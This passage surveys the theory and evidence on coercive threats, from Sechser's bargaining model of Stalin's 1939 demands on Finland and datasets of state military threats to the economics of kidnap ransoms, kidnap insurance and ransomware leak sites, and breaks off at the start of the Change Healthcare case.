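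Suppose that the threatener has a 0.6 chance of winning a war and that fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. The target expects 0.3 from fighting, so the threatener demands 0.7 and leaves the target 0.3. The threatener would expect only 0.5 from fighting. A weaker threatener would demand less, and the target would be just as likely to accept.

Suppose that the target may be either tough, with a war cost of 0.1, or weak, with a war cost of 0.3. These costs include how much the target minds its losses, so the same casualties may matter more to one government than to another. The threatener knows how likely each type is but not which it faces. It can't simply ask, because the target has the incentive to lie that Fearon described. Soviet negotiators tried something close to asking when they went over a map with the Finns, repeatedly raising whether Finland might give up this island.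 The Finns saw what they were doing and refused to cooperate.

Only two demands are worth considering. Both types will accept 0.7, and the weak type alone will accept 0.9. Anything between the two carries the same risk as 0.9 for a smaller reward, and anything above 0.9 means certain war. If the chance of a tough target is *τ*, the high demand brings the threatener 0.5 with probability *τ* (from the war) and 0.9 otherwise. This is better than a safe 0.7 as long as *τ* is below 0.5. Writing *c* for the threatener's cost of war, *t* for the tough target's and *w* for the weak target's, the comparison is

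*τ*(*p* − *c*) + (1 − *τ*)(*p* + *w*) > *p* + *t*,

which reduces to *τ* < (*w* − *t*)/(*c* + *w*). The numerator is the extra amount that the threatener can get from a weak target. The denominator is what it loses by making the high demand of a tough target instead of a weak one.

With a 30 per cent chance of a tough target, the high demand has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.78, so the threatener makes it. War follows 30 per cent of the time and destroys 0.2, so the expected waste is 0.06. Neither side has miscalculated, because the threatener would make the same demand again on the same information and the tough target is right to refuse.

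The threatener gains 0.08 on average by gambling, and it has no reason to care about most of the damage, because nearly all of it falls on the target. A tough target ends up with 0.3 either way, since it expects 0.3 from war and would keep 0.3 after a demand for 0.7. A weak target keeps 0.1 instead of 0.3. Averaged over the two types, the target loses 0.14, of which 0.08 goes to the threatener and 0.06 is wasted.

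A reputation for toughness makes war more likely until it reaches the threshold at which the threatener lowers its demand. A threatener that thinks the target 49 per cent likely to be tough still makes the high demand, and war follows 49 per cent of the time. At 51 per cent, it asks for 0.7 and there is no war. Sechser stresses what happens above the threshold and concludes that threats succeed more often against targets with a reputation for resolve, because threateners ask less of them.

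### Refusing for the sake of the next dispute

The Finns also had to think about what Stalin would want afterwards. Sechser adds a second dispute with a weight *δ*, which combines the chance that the dispute arises with how much the parties care about the future. Let *δ* be 0.5.

A weak target that accepts a demand for 0.9 keeps 0.1 now. But accepting shows that it is weak, so the threatener will demand 0.9 again in the second dispute. The 0.1 it keeps then counts for 0.05 today, for a total of 0.15. If it refuses, it also expects 0.1 from the war, but the threatener takes it for a tough target and demands only 0.7 in the second dispute. The 0.3 it keeps then counts for 0.15 today, for a total of 0.25. A weak target therefore refuses 0.9, which it would have accepted if this were the only dispute. The most it will accept is 0.8, or in general *p* + *w* − *δ*(*w* − *t*).

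The threatener can allow for this by asking for 0.8. It gives up 0.1 in the first dispute and recovers the same amount, in present value, in the second, when it knows which targets are weak. The threshold stays at 0.5, and with a 30 per cent chance of a tough target, the risk of war is still 30 per cent. So if the threatener understands the target's concern for its reputation, that concern lowers the first demand without making war more likely.

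The result is much worse if the threatener overlooks the second dispute and asks for 0.9, because both types would refuse and war would be certain. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) gives a similar explanation for why strong states' threats fail, and uses the Finnish crisis to illustrate it. A threatener can compensate for the target's loss of reputation with a smaller demand or a payment, but military strength makes the threatener more likely to underestimate that loss and offer too little.

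Giving way doesn't always damage a target's reputation. Weak and tough targets both accept a demand for 0.7, so accepting it doesn't reveal which type the target is. Treisman (2004) makes the same observation about appeasement, and also argues that it often seems to work better than fighting to demonstrate resolve. On this view, a weak target should worry less about conceding in itself than about conceding something a tough target would have refused.

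Sechser places no upper limit on the weight of the second dispute, but the sorting works only if the weight is below 1. At 1.5, a weak target would be certain to accept only demands up to 0.6, which a tough target would accept too. Any demand above 0.7 would risk war with both types. This matters for Finland because its leaders feared that the next dispute would be about independence, which they presumably valued more than Hanko.

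### How greater strength can raise the risk

In Sechser's model, a stronger threatener demands more because it expects the target to be more afraid, so it does not necessarily get its way more often.

Suppose that the threatener rearms. Its chance of winning rises to 0.62 and its own cost of war falls to 0.05, while the target's cost rises by a fifth, to 0.12 if it is tough and 0.36 if it is weak. The safe demand is now 0.74 and the bold one 0.98. The gap between the demands is wider and the threatener loses less if the bold one is refused, so the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the chance of a tough target is 55 per cent, the threatener now makes the bold demand and runs a 55 per cent risk of war, whereas before rearming it would have made the safe demand and avoided war. If every value of *τ* between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the overall chance of war equals half the square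 of the threshold, so rearming raises that chance from 12.5 to about 17 per cent. The threatener is still better off on average than before it rearmed.

This effect has a limit, though, because the threatener cannot demand more than the whole stake, which is 1. With the original costs and a 0.8 chance of winning, the formula gives a bold demand of 1.1, which has to be cut to 1. Even a tough target would concede 0.9, so the bold demand can gain only 0.1 more, and the threshold falls to one third. More power therefore raises the risk of war while the target still has a fair amount to lose, but a threatener with an overwhelming advantage may have less reason to take chances. This complicates the Finnish case, because the Soviet Union was a great power facing a country of fewer than four million people.

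### The model and the Finnish refusal

Stalin had better information than most threateners. Soviet intelligence reported the Finnish cabinet's discussions to him within a day, and passed on British telegrams indicating that Finland could expect no help from abroad. But these reports didn't show how hard the Finns would fight. On 4 November the Soviet legation in Helsinki reported a speech in which the prime minister, Aimo Cajander, promised to defend the country to the last man, but a weak government would have said the same. Eight days later the legation reported grumbling reservists, deserters and drunken soldiers in the streets. Stalin stuck to most of his demands, apparently confident that the Finns would give way. A threatener in the model behaves in roughly the same way when it thinks a tough target is unlikely.

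Stalin also offered Finland twice as much land as he asked for, the kind of compensation that Sechser recommends. But the offered land did little for Finland's security, while the land he wanted did a great deal, so the offer didn't address Finland's main worry.

The Soviet concessions of 23 October are harder to fit into Sechser's model. In its reply that day, the Soviet government called its original proposals minimum terms and then reduced them, and the Finns concluded that more reductions would come. Trager (2024), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, analyses bargaining in which an offer of compromise makes the other side think that the state offering it would concede still more, although states have reason to make such offers anyway. Sechser's threatener can't send this signal because it makes only one demand. Molotov later announced the terms in public, which made further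 retreat embarrassing, but by then the Finns had already seen the Soviet government lower its stated minimum once.

The Finns were also very unsure whether Stalin would attack. Cajander and the foreign minister, Eljas Erkko, thought he was probably bluffing, while Marshal Mannerheim, who thought Finland would do badly in a war, favoured an agreement. Moscow had set no deadline and issued no formal ultimatum. In the model, both sides know that refusal means war. If a weak target in the one-dispute example instead believes that refusal brings only an even chance of war, the most it will concede falls from 0.9 to 0.45. A threatener that intends to fight expects 0.5 from war, so it won't accept 0.45. War is then certain even with a weak target, and the target's hidden resolve plays no part in causing it. I think Finnish doubt about the threat did at least as much as Stalin's misjudgement to prevent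 a settlement.

Finnish leaders also doubted that Stalin would stop if they gave way. On 1 November Erkko pointed out that the Soviet demands conflicted with existing treaties and asked what guarantee there was that the Soviet Union would respect new ones. In the reputation model, a concession invites further demands because of what it reveals. Fearon describes how a concession can also invite them when it gives up a source of strength. A state that gives up territory may be weaker in the next dispute, even if it is tough and the other side knows it. Fearon's 1995 article on war used Finland as an example of this problem, according to the reading notes in Positive Peace Edits' *Fearon 1995* (2025).

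The Finnish offers fit Fearon's account better. One might expect a government concerned mainly with its reputation to resist every concession, or at least every one that looked like weakness. Finland offered islands, part of the Isthmus and part of the Arctic peninsula. It refused the concessions that would have made a later attack easier: a Soviet base on its south coast and a border that it thought ran too close to the port of Viipuri to be safe.

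Whether such an attack would have come depends on what Stalin wanted, and historians disagree about that. He attended most of the meetings himself, reduced his terms more than once and offered land in exchange, which makes little sense if he meant to annex the whole country. But the secret protocol had assigned Finland to him, and Ziemke records that in June 1939 he ordered a plan for a "counterblow" in case of a Finnish provocation. Sechser's own accounts differ in emphasis. In the chapter that contains his model, Stalin wants concessions and would prefer to avoid a war. *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse* (Sechser, 2022), a newspaper article comparing Finland with Ukraine, says that Stalin invaded to take territory and install a puppet regime. Both may be true, since Stalin could have settled on the larger aim after the talks failed. If he had held it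 all along, no concession would have prevented war, and the model doesn't apply.

The Baltic states, which had accepted Soviet bases, lost their independence in 1940, while Finland kept its own. This is some evidence that fighting was worth the losses, though we can't know what would have happened if Finland had agreed to the Soviet demands. Fighting also didn't end the demands. In July 1940 the Soviet Union asked for the right to run its trains across Finland to Hanko.

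The war was also unlike the single lottery in the model. The winner didn't take everything, and the fighting gave each side information that the talks had not. By late January Stalin knew that Finland was not going to collapse, and by March the Finnish commanders knew that they couldn't hold the Isthmus much longer. Both then preferred to settle, so bargaining resumed during the war. Sechser acknowledges that the lottery and the absence of third parties are simplifications. Stalin worried that Britain and France would intervene, and a Finnish government could give up territory only if five sixths of parliament approved.

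Finally, in the model, the threatener cannot back down after a refusal. This makes no difference in the example, because war is worth 0.5 to the threatener and giving up is worth nothing. It made little difference in 1939 either, since Stalin expected a short campaign with few losses that would get him the land. But a threatener whose chance of winning is smaller than its own cost of war would, like Alice, rather give up than fight.

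## Military threats between states, 1918–2001: why strength does not bring compliance

Sechser's model explains why a strong state may knowingly risk a refusal, but the Finnish crisis alone can't show how often targets refuse. It is one of 210 episodes in Sechser's Militarized Compellent Threats dataset, which covers 1918 to 2001. Most of the threateners were stronger than their targets, as the Soviet Union was, but fewer than half of the threats brought full compliance. Threateners with smaller military budgets than their targets succeeded more often than those with larger ones.

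### What the dataset counts

Sechser counts an episode if one state explicitly demanded that another make a material change and threatened military force if the other refused. The state could make the threat in words or by moving troops when it issued the demand. He leaves out threats against rebels and terrorist groups, threats between states already at war, and demands too vague for the target to know what would satisfy them. He also leaves out seizures followed by a warning. In 1996, for example, Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a disputed islet and telling each other to drop their claims. Either could have complied by doing nothing, so he treats these threats as deterrent.

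Several demands backed by one threat count as one episode, as with the long list of demands Japan presented to China in 1936. Britain and France made a new threat each time they demanded reparations from Germany after the First World War, so each of those crises counts as a separate episode. In 24 episodes, more than one state made the threat, so there are 242 pairs of threatener and target in total.

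Sechser's dataset includes threats that may have been insincere. Some threateners were bluffing, and others may have wanted a refusal as a pretext for war or meant to attack whatever the answer. Insincerity is often obvious only afterwards, and the target had to decide without knowing this. But including these threats means that some of the failures in the dataset were never real attempts to get compliance, and if the threatener wanted a war, its decision to fight is not puzzling.

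For each episode, Sechser records whether the target complied fully, partly or not at all, and whether the threatener used violent force at any point. If the threatener used force, he also records how much of its demand it eventually obtained. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990 and an American-led coalition drove it out, so the threat counts as a failure even though the threateners got what they had demanded. Iran released its American hostages in 1981, but the threat of force had faded by then, so the release doesn't count as compliance either.

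### Who got their way

The target complied fully in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41.4 per cent. In some of the other 123, the target gave up part of what the threatener wanted.

| Threatener | Episodes | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more than the target on its military | 163 | 36.2% |
| Did not spend more | 47 | 59.6% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18.2% |
| Had no such advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
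| Made a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| Made no show of force | 48 | 12.5% |
| Was a democracy | 65 | 40.0% |
| Was not a democracy | 145 | 42.1% |

The figures for democracies are evidence against a well-known theory that their threats are easier to believe because voters punish leaders who back down. The figures for shows of force look more encouraging for threateners, and Sechser takes them as support for the idea that costly signals make threats credible. But it isn't clear how a show of force would work. In *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, Post and Sechser describe how theorists disagree about this. Some think visible military moves make it embarrassing to retreat, while others think they just put the threatener in a better position to fight.

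Glick-Unterman (2020), in *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, catalogued American presidents' threats and military mobilisations since 1970 and found that, beyond some point, costlier signals went with less capitulation. His case studies of the two wars with Iraq suggest this is because the threat may already be failing by the time a government sends its costliest signals, and the troops may be there to prepare for war. Early capitulation can also produce this pattern, since a target that gives in at once leaves the threatener no reason to mobilise.

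### Stricter definitions and the use of force

Other counts of the same threats give a success rate of about 30 per cent. In *Standoffs*, a chapter on nuclear weapons in crises, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) count a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the threatener used no force. They also count every pair of threatener and target separately, so a joint threat by three states counts three times. In 1968 the Soviet Union demanded that Czechoslovakia reverse its political reforms, and Czechoslovakia did so after an invasion that met little armed resistance. Sechser's article counts this as a success, while Sechser and Fuhrmann count it as a failure. The stricter rule is better for a study of executed threats, because a target that gives in after an attack has already suffered some of the threatened harm.

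Sechser's article says that threateners imposed their demands by force in many cases, but not how many refusals led to force. Sechser and Fuhrmann list 41 failed threats by nuclear-armed states, again counted by pairs of states. A partial count shows that force followed in at least 17 of these pairs. Britain attacked Egypt in 1956 and Argentina in 1982, Israel attacked Egypt in 1967, China invaded Vietnam in 1979, and the United States invaded Panama in 1989. The other cases come from the invasion of Czechoslovakia, the American attacks on North Vietnam and Cambodia, and the later campaigns against Iraq, Serbia and Afghanistan. Including smaller raids would raise the total. These threateners were mostly great powers and their wars are the famous ones, so the proportion may not hold for other threateners.

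Many of the states that made these threats could get what they wanted by fighting. Britain could retake the Falkland Islands, and the United States could remove Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega. But when North Korea seized the American spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968 and refused to release it, bombing North Korea would not have brought the crew home, and the United States did not attack. Reputation seems a weaker motive for carrying out a threat. According to a University of Virginia web page, Sechser has found that doing so brings a state few benefits to its reputation and has considerable drawbacks.

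### Threats that leave no record

States choose whom to threaten, and they don't need to threaten anyone who gives way without being told to. The table therefore doesn't show that a state could improve its chances by cutting its military budget.

Suppose a strong state and a weak state each have 100 disputes. In 60 of the strong state's disputes, the other side gives way as soon as it learns what the strong state wants. The strong state threatens the remaining 40 opponents, and 12 comply. The weak state gets its way without a threat in only 10 disputes. It then threatens only the 20 remaining opponents that seem most likely to yield, and 12 comply. A dataset of explicit threats would show a success rate of 30 per cent for the strong state and 60 per cent for the weak one, although the strong state got its way in 72 disputes and the weak one in 22.

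Nobody knows how many silent concessions there are, but there is evidence that states are selective about making threats. *Ballots and Blackmail*, an article in *International Studies Quarterly*, reports that pairs of democracies are significantly less likely than other pairs to threaten each other. The threatener also chooses how much to demand. In Sechser's bargaining model, a stronger threatener demands more, so its strength needn't make the target more willing to accept.

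### Demands that are too large

Some political scientists think that strong states' threats fail because they demand too much. In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser attributes this view to Michael Allen and Benjamin Fordham. He attributes a version of it to Phil Haun, who argues that the United States often demands regime change or valuable territory from the target's homeland. A government that would lose power by complying has little reason to comply, even when the threat is frightening.

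This fits some American failures, but many of the failed demands were modest. Besides the *Pueblo*, the United States failed to obtain the release of the merchant ship *Mayaguez* from Cambodia in 1975 and of its embassy staff from Iran in 1979. Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that none of these targets would have lost much materially by complying. They also find that only 51 per cent of demands by nuclear-armed states concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 per cent for other states. These categories are crude, since a demand for an uninhabited island counts as high-stakes and a demand to end support for an allied rebel army does not. Still, the figures are no evidence that the most heavily armed states habitually ask for the most.

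### Whether force has become too cheap

In *Cheap Threats* (2016), the political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that the United States struggles to coerce weak states because using force requires so little sacrifice from it. Since late in the Cold War, it has relied on volunteer troops, contractors, allies, precision air strikes and drones, and has borrowed to pay for wars. A threat shows resolve only if a less determined government would not make it, and even a government that cares little about a dispute will threaten and bomb if doing so takes little sacrifice.

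For example, suppose a government would lose 1 unit of value by fighting an air campaign and 20 by fighting a ground war. A government that values its aim at 5 and one that values it at 50 would both be willing to bomb, but only the second would invade. A target that can survive the bombing therefore can't tell from it whether the government would also invade. In Chamberlain's case studies, Saddam Hussein in 1991 and 2003 and Muammar Qaddafi in 2011 thought the Americans might bomb for a while and then leave.

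Chamberlain's statistical evidence is that the success rate of American threats fell from 55 per cent during the Cold War to 25 per cent afterwards. These rates are based on only 11 threats in the first period and 8 in the second, and Sechser disputes three of the early successes. He finds no evidence that a nuclear threat the United States supposedly made to China in 1953 ever reached Chinese officials. In 1970 American ships moved into the Mediterranean while Syrian tanks were invading Jordan, but the ships were there to deter the Soviet Union, and breakdowns and Jordanian resistance stopped the tanks. After the American bombing of Hanoi in December 1972, North Vietnam signed terms almost identical to those it had accepted three months earlier. If these three cases count as failures, the Cold War success rate falls to 27 per cent, almost the same as the rate afterwards.

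Sechser also questions the logic, asking why a target would doubt that the United States will use force, or keep using it, if force is only a small burden for it. He answers that the burden is still too large, because defeating a stubborn opponent would take a long ground war. President Obama said publicly that he would not send ground troops to Libya, so Qaddafi did not have to guess. On this account, American signals have been too clear, because the great care the government takes to avoid casualties shows that it minds them.

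Sechser's criticism is convincing, but it does not refute all of Chamberlain's argument. In the example above, cheap bombing makes a threat to bomb more credible, but not a threat to invade. Sanctions may create a similar problem. The Stimson Center's *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy* finds that American military coercion works less well when sanctions accompany it, and suggests that sanctions may make the United States look unwilling to bear the costs of fighting. Another possible explanation is that governments use sanctions mainly against opponents they already expect to be stubborn.

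### The assurance dilemma

A target may believe a threat and still refuse, because it expects to suffer even if it complies. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, argues that threateners face an assurance dilemma, in which steps that make a threat more credible also make it harder for the target to believe it will be spared if it complies. The book's introduction, *When Do Threats Work?*, cites estimates that American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time. Pauly examines four attempts to stop a country from acquiring nuclear weapons, using sources that include recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings with his advisers.

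South Africa was under pressure over both its nuclear programme and apartheid. Its leaders concluded that even if they gave way on the nuclear programme, sanctions would continue over apartheid. A threatener can reduce the fear that concessions will bring no relief by attaching a separate punishment to each demand. In the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement, the Obama administration made clear that it was bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme, not its missiles or foreign policy.

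A target may also worry that someone else will punish it even if it complies. Israel took no part in the talks with Iran and could have attacked anyway. Pauly finds that Iran began negotiating only once an Israeli attack no longer seemed likely, which is hard to explain if threats alone produce concessions.

Complying can also give away damaging information. In the 1990s Iraq destroyed its banned weapons programmes and let inspectors in, but it admitted only the past work it thought they already knew about. Saddam came to believe that sanctions would continue whatever he did, and told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In 2003, by contrast, American and British negotiators privately showed Libyan officials intelligence about Libya's nuclear purchases, so that Qaddafi could see that a confession would reveal little new.

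The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 made threats against Libya much more believable. Many people concluded that it frightened Qaddafi into giving up his weapons programme. In Pauly's account, it also made him more afraid that his opponents would attack once he had disarmed, so he asked for assurances. He received them and made the deal. Eight years later, American and British air power helped to overthrow him.

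These cases show that the fear of punishment after compliance is real and sometimes justified, but they show less clearly how much of the general failure rate it explains. In 2003 Iran curtailed its work on nuclear weapons under the threat of an American attack, although the United States did not try to reassure it. Iran did keep part of the programme going in secret. In South Africa and Iraq, sanctions were already in force for much of the period. A target already under sanctions needs to believe that the threatener will lift them, which may be harder than believing that it won't impose them in the first place.

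Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested part of the argument with an experiment in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to imagine a crisis in 2025 in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers, and threatens to harass American forces in the region if it refuses. Some respondents read that China was the stronger military power there, and others that the United States was. Separately, some read that China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

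Chinese superiority raised respondents' belief in the threat by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, but it also raised their expectation of harassment even if the United States gave way, by about 0.2 points. A record of keeping agreements reduced that expectation by about 0.3 points and made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist. It had no detectable effect on belief in the threat.

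So greater strength weakened assurance, as Pauly would expect, but on balance it made respondents more willing to concede. Cebul and colleagues suggest that greater strength could make concession less likely if the target already found the threat credible, since it would then add little to the threat but still weaken the assurance. That is plausible when the United States threatens a small country, but the experiment didn't test it. The respondents were also ordinary citizens of a superpower, with nothing to lose if they chose badly.

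Evidence from real threats is similar. In a dataset of more than 200 threats, Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, finds that targets give in more readily when they don't expect further challenges. He thinks this is because targets care about their reputation, while Cebul and colleagues think targets refuse because they expect more demands whatever they do. The two explanations are hard to separate with historical data, but the difference matters to a target, because refusing can protect its reputation only if the threatener would otherwise have made more demands.

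### The argument over nuclear weapons

Researchers disagree about whether nuclear weapons, the extreme case of military strength, help a state that makes threats. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal (2009) studied 36 international crises involving at least one nuclear-armed state. They found that these states were more likely to prevail over opponents without nuclear weapons, but that the advantage shrank or disappeared when both sides had them. They argue that the weapons help even when nobody mentions them, because every opponent has to take them into account.

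Sechser and Fuhrmann object that most of the crises in the database Beardsley and Asal used involved no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages in the Congo. The Soviet Union denounced the rescue, and the database records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, though neither had demanded anything of the other. The database also counts military victories such as the 1991 Gulf War as successes, even though that war took place because a threat had failed.

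In "Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail", Sechser and Fuhrmann apply a strict definition of success to Sechser's dataset and find that threats by nuclear-armed states worked 20 per cent of the time and those by other states 32 per cent. After they allow for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, the estimated rates are 29 and 41 per cent, a gap that could be due to chance. They argue that nuclear threats are hard to believe because nuclear weapons are of little use for taking territory or freeing hostages, and because using them would bring a political backlash out of proportion to what the threatener usually has at stake.

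Selection could still hide a benefit, for example if nuclear-armed states made threats only in the hardest disputes. Sechser and Fuhrmann check for this by jointly modelling which states make threats and which threats succeed, and their conclusion doesn't change. This is useful evidence, but such a model can account only for measured differences between disputes.

*Compelling with the Bomb?*, a January 2024 draft by Downes and Glaser, argues that these statistics don't test nuclear threats. It finds a nuclear threat in only six of the 50 pairs in Sechser's dataset with a nuclear-armed threatener. It also finds ten demands since 1945 that were backed by an open or implied threat to use nuclear weapons, and judges three of them successful. The United States threatened Japan with more atomic bombs in 1945 and put its nuclear forces on high alert over the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. In 1969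 the Soviet Union let China learn that it was sounding out other governments about a strike on Chinese nuclear sites, and China returned to talks about their border.

Downes and Glaser expect the nuclear balance to matter mainly when the threat comes as a surprise. If a target knows from the start that a dispute may turn nuclear, it will give way early unless it cares a great deal about the outcome. The targets still holding out when the nuclear threat arrives are the determined ones, so the size of the threatener's arsenal no longer predicts who will yield. Japan, however, didn't know that the United States had an atomic bomb, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had expected to finish installing the missiles in Cuba before anyone noticed, so neither had been able to give way early.

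By their own classification, surprise played a part in four of the ten threats, and two of those four succeeded, compared with one of the other six. This fits the theory, but reclassifying a single case would change the pattern, and several cases are open to dispute. Sechser and Fuhrmann count the Soviet threats against Britain and France during the Suez crisis of 1956 as successes because both countries withdrew. Downes and Glaser count them as a failure because both countries very probably withdrew for other reasons. The two pairs of researchers disagree less than their labels suggest. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear threats may have worked in 1962 and 1969, and Downes and Glaser accept that the conditions for success are rare.

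Downes and Glaser also doubt that many targets have quietly conceded because they feared a nuclear threat that nobody had yet made. A target would do better to wait, since the threat might never come and the target could still concede if it did. They add that nobody would expect a nuclear threat over a minor matter, so any such concession would be large enough for historians to notice. This reasoning is fairly persuasive for nuclear threats but less so for conventional ones, because a small country can drop a minor claim against a powerful neighbour without anyone recording why.

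## Ransom: kidnappers, ransomware gangs and refusals to pay

States make few military threats, and their disputes differ from one another, but kidnappers and ransomware gangs make much the same demand of one target after another. Each payment affects what they demand of the next target, and how they treat a target that pays affects whether others will pay. When a target refuses, a kidnapper who kills the hostage loses the only thing he can exchange for a ransom, whereas a gang that publishes stolen files loses almost nothing.

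### A kidnapper who may lose his temper

*A simple game model of kidnapping* (Selten, 1976) reduces a ransom negotiation to a few moves. The kidnapper demands a sum *D*, and the family offers a sum *C*, which may be smaller. The kidnapper then either takes the offer and frees the hostage, or kills the hostage and gets nothing. In either case, the police catch him with probability *q*. If they catch him after he has freed the hostage, the family gets its money back.

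A kidnapper who cares only about his own gains is in Alice's position and will take any offer, however small, so the family has no reason to pay. To explain why families do pay, Selten assumed that a low offer might provoke the kidnapper into killing the hostage against his own interests. The probability of this is

*a*(1 − *C*/*D*),

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1. The risk is zero if the family offers the full demand, and *a* if it offers nothing.

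Suppose that *a* is 0.5, the police have a 20 per cent chance of catching the kidnapper, and the family would find the hostage's death as bad as losing $1.2 million.

| Demand | Offer | Risk of killing | Family's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | nothing | 50% | $600,000 |
| $500,000 | $250,000 | 25% | $450,000 |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | 0% | $400,000 |
| $1,000,000 | nothing | 50% | $600,000 |
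| $1,000,000 | $250,000 | 37.5% | $575,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 0% | $800,000 |

The family does best to meet a demand for $500,000 in full. If the kidnapper asks for $1 million, its best offer falls to $250,000, and if he asks for $1.5 million or more, it offers nothing. Greed therefore costs him money. Allowing for the chance of arrest, he can expect to keep $400,000 from the smaller demand and only $125,000 from the larger one. With *W* for the family's loss if the hostage dies, the most he can ask for and still receive in full is

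*D* = *aW*/((1 + *a*)(1 − *q*)).

A kidnapper who knows all these numbers asks for exactly that, the family pays, and nobody dies. In the model, a killing happens only if somebody misjudges. If the kidnapper wrongly believes the family would feel the death as a loss of $2.4 million, he asks for $1 million, the family offers $250,000, and the hostage has a 37.5 per cent chance of dying. Stalin may have misjudged Finland in a similar way. A kidnapper can also ask for more if he seems more dangerous. If *a* were 0.9, he could ask for about $710,000.

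Better policing raises the ransom demand but makes kidnapping less attractive overall. If the chance of arrest doubles to 40 per cent, the demand rises to about $667,000, because the family is more likely to recover its money and so will pay more. The kidnapper still expects to keep $400,000, but he runs twice the risk of prison.

In *Kidnapping model*, Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017) let the chance of arrest depend on whether the hostage survives. If the police try harder after a killing, the kidnapper has another reason to release the hostage. If he is more likely to be caught after a release, for example because the hostage has seen his face, he may choose to kill. Iqbal and colleagues also include the family's extra suffering if the killer stays free. They write that a greater chance of catching killers raises the ransom demand, but their formula implies the opposite. A family that expects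 the killer to be caught has slightly less to fear from refusing, so it will pay slightly less.

### How insurers hold ransoms down

Selten's game has only one family and one kidnapper, so it leaves out the effect of a ransom on other families. When a family pays a large sum quickly, other kidnappers raise their prices and new ones enter the business, as *Ronald Coase and Hijack for Ransom* (Shortland, 2015) describes. Suppose a family pays $200,000 in the first week, when two months of bargaining would have brought the price down to $50,000. It has spent an extra $150,000 to avoid seven terrible weeks, and many people would think that worth the money. But if ten later families each have to pay $30,000 more as a result, they lose $300,000 between them, with no say in the first family's decision.

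Companies that sell kidnap insurance will pay some of the later ransoms, so they have a reason to care about those later families. But each company would also like to bring its own client home quickly and leave its competitors to keep ransoms low. Shortland (2016), in *Governing kidnap for ransom*, notes that economic theory predicts that either a single firm would take over such a market or a government would step in. Instead, about 20 firms compete for customers, all through Lloyd's of London, an insurance marketplace, according to The Week's *The weird world of kidnapping insurance*.

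Kidnap insurers at Lloyd's compete on price and service but follow common rules when negotiating. Shortland explains, in a newspaper article quoted in Boing Boing's *How Lloyds of London solved the precarious market for kidnapping ransoms* (2016), that Lloyd's can exclude an insurer that breaks the rules and leaves others to bear the cost. An excluded firm would struggle to do business elsewhere, because former hostages and their employers say little about what they paid, and nobody can price the insurance without that information. The insurers also supply consultants to guide the bargaining. The consultants usually start low and raise their offers by smaller and smaller amounts, so that the kidnappers conclude the money is running out.

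Most kidnappings handled this way end with a payment of thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, and The Week puts the hostage's chance of coming home alive at about 97.5 per cent. That figure doesn't show how many lives the negotiators save, because people with kidnap insurance tend to work for careful employers, and kidnappers who want money have good reason to keep any hostage alive. Still, it suggests that hard bargaining over the price isn't necessarily very dangerous when the kidnapper has nothing to sell but the hostage.

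Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Kidnap Insurance* (2017) points out that if insurers resisted high demands too stubbornly, negotiations would break down and nobody would want the insurance. It adds that uninsured families, or governments acting for them, can spoil the market by paying too much.

### Why ransomware gangs publish

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a target's files so that nobody can open them without a key, which the gang offers to sell. In the early 2020s, gangs increasingly stole copies of the files as well and threatened to publish them on a "leak site" if the target refused to pay. Some gangs now steal files without encrypting them.

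Ransomware gangs often publish a victim's data when the victim refuses to pay. In July 2026 a gang called Everest demanded $12.3 million from the Swiss train manufacturer Stadler Rail. The company refused, and Everest leaked 201 gigabytes of its data. Another gang, Rhysida, demanded about $2.3 million from the state government of Berlin. When Berlin refused, Rhysida published 5.7 terabytes of files that included citizens' personal information, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*.

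Publication came too late to make Stadler or Berlin pay, but it may frighten later targets into paying, and it costs so little that even a tiny effect justifies it. Suppose that posting the files costs a gang $1,000 in time and storage, and that it expects to attack 100 more organisations and ask each for $400,000. Publication covers its cost if it raises each target's chance of paying by one in 40,000, whereas Alice would need a much better reason to spend $500 pressing her button.

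The other drawbacks of carrying out the threat are small too. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), most of the gangs attacking Britain are based in Russia. Shortland argues in King's College London's *From Somali pirates to ransomware* that the Russian state protects such hackers and treats them more or less as internet start-ups. A gang that is safe from arrest at home has little reason to fear the extra penalty for publishing stolen data.

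Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reports that gangs listed 2,830 organisations on leak sites between July and September 2026, the highest quarterly total on record. This total doesn't measure how many threats were carried out, because gangs may list a target to pressure it, and they also exaggerate. Infosecurity Magazine reported a separate count of 2,627 claimed attacks over the same three months, of which the organisations had confirmed only 247.

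### Change Healthcare pays and faces a second demand

On 21 February 2024 the BlackCat gang, also known as ALPHV, attacked Change Healthcare, the largest processor of medical claims in the United States. Pharmacies and hospitals across the country could not process prescriptions or get paid. BlackCat's operators supplied the software and the brand, and independent hackers, known as affiliates, broke into the targets in return for a share of the ransom.

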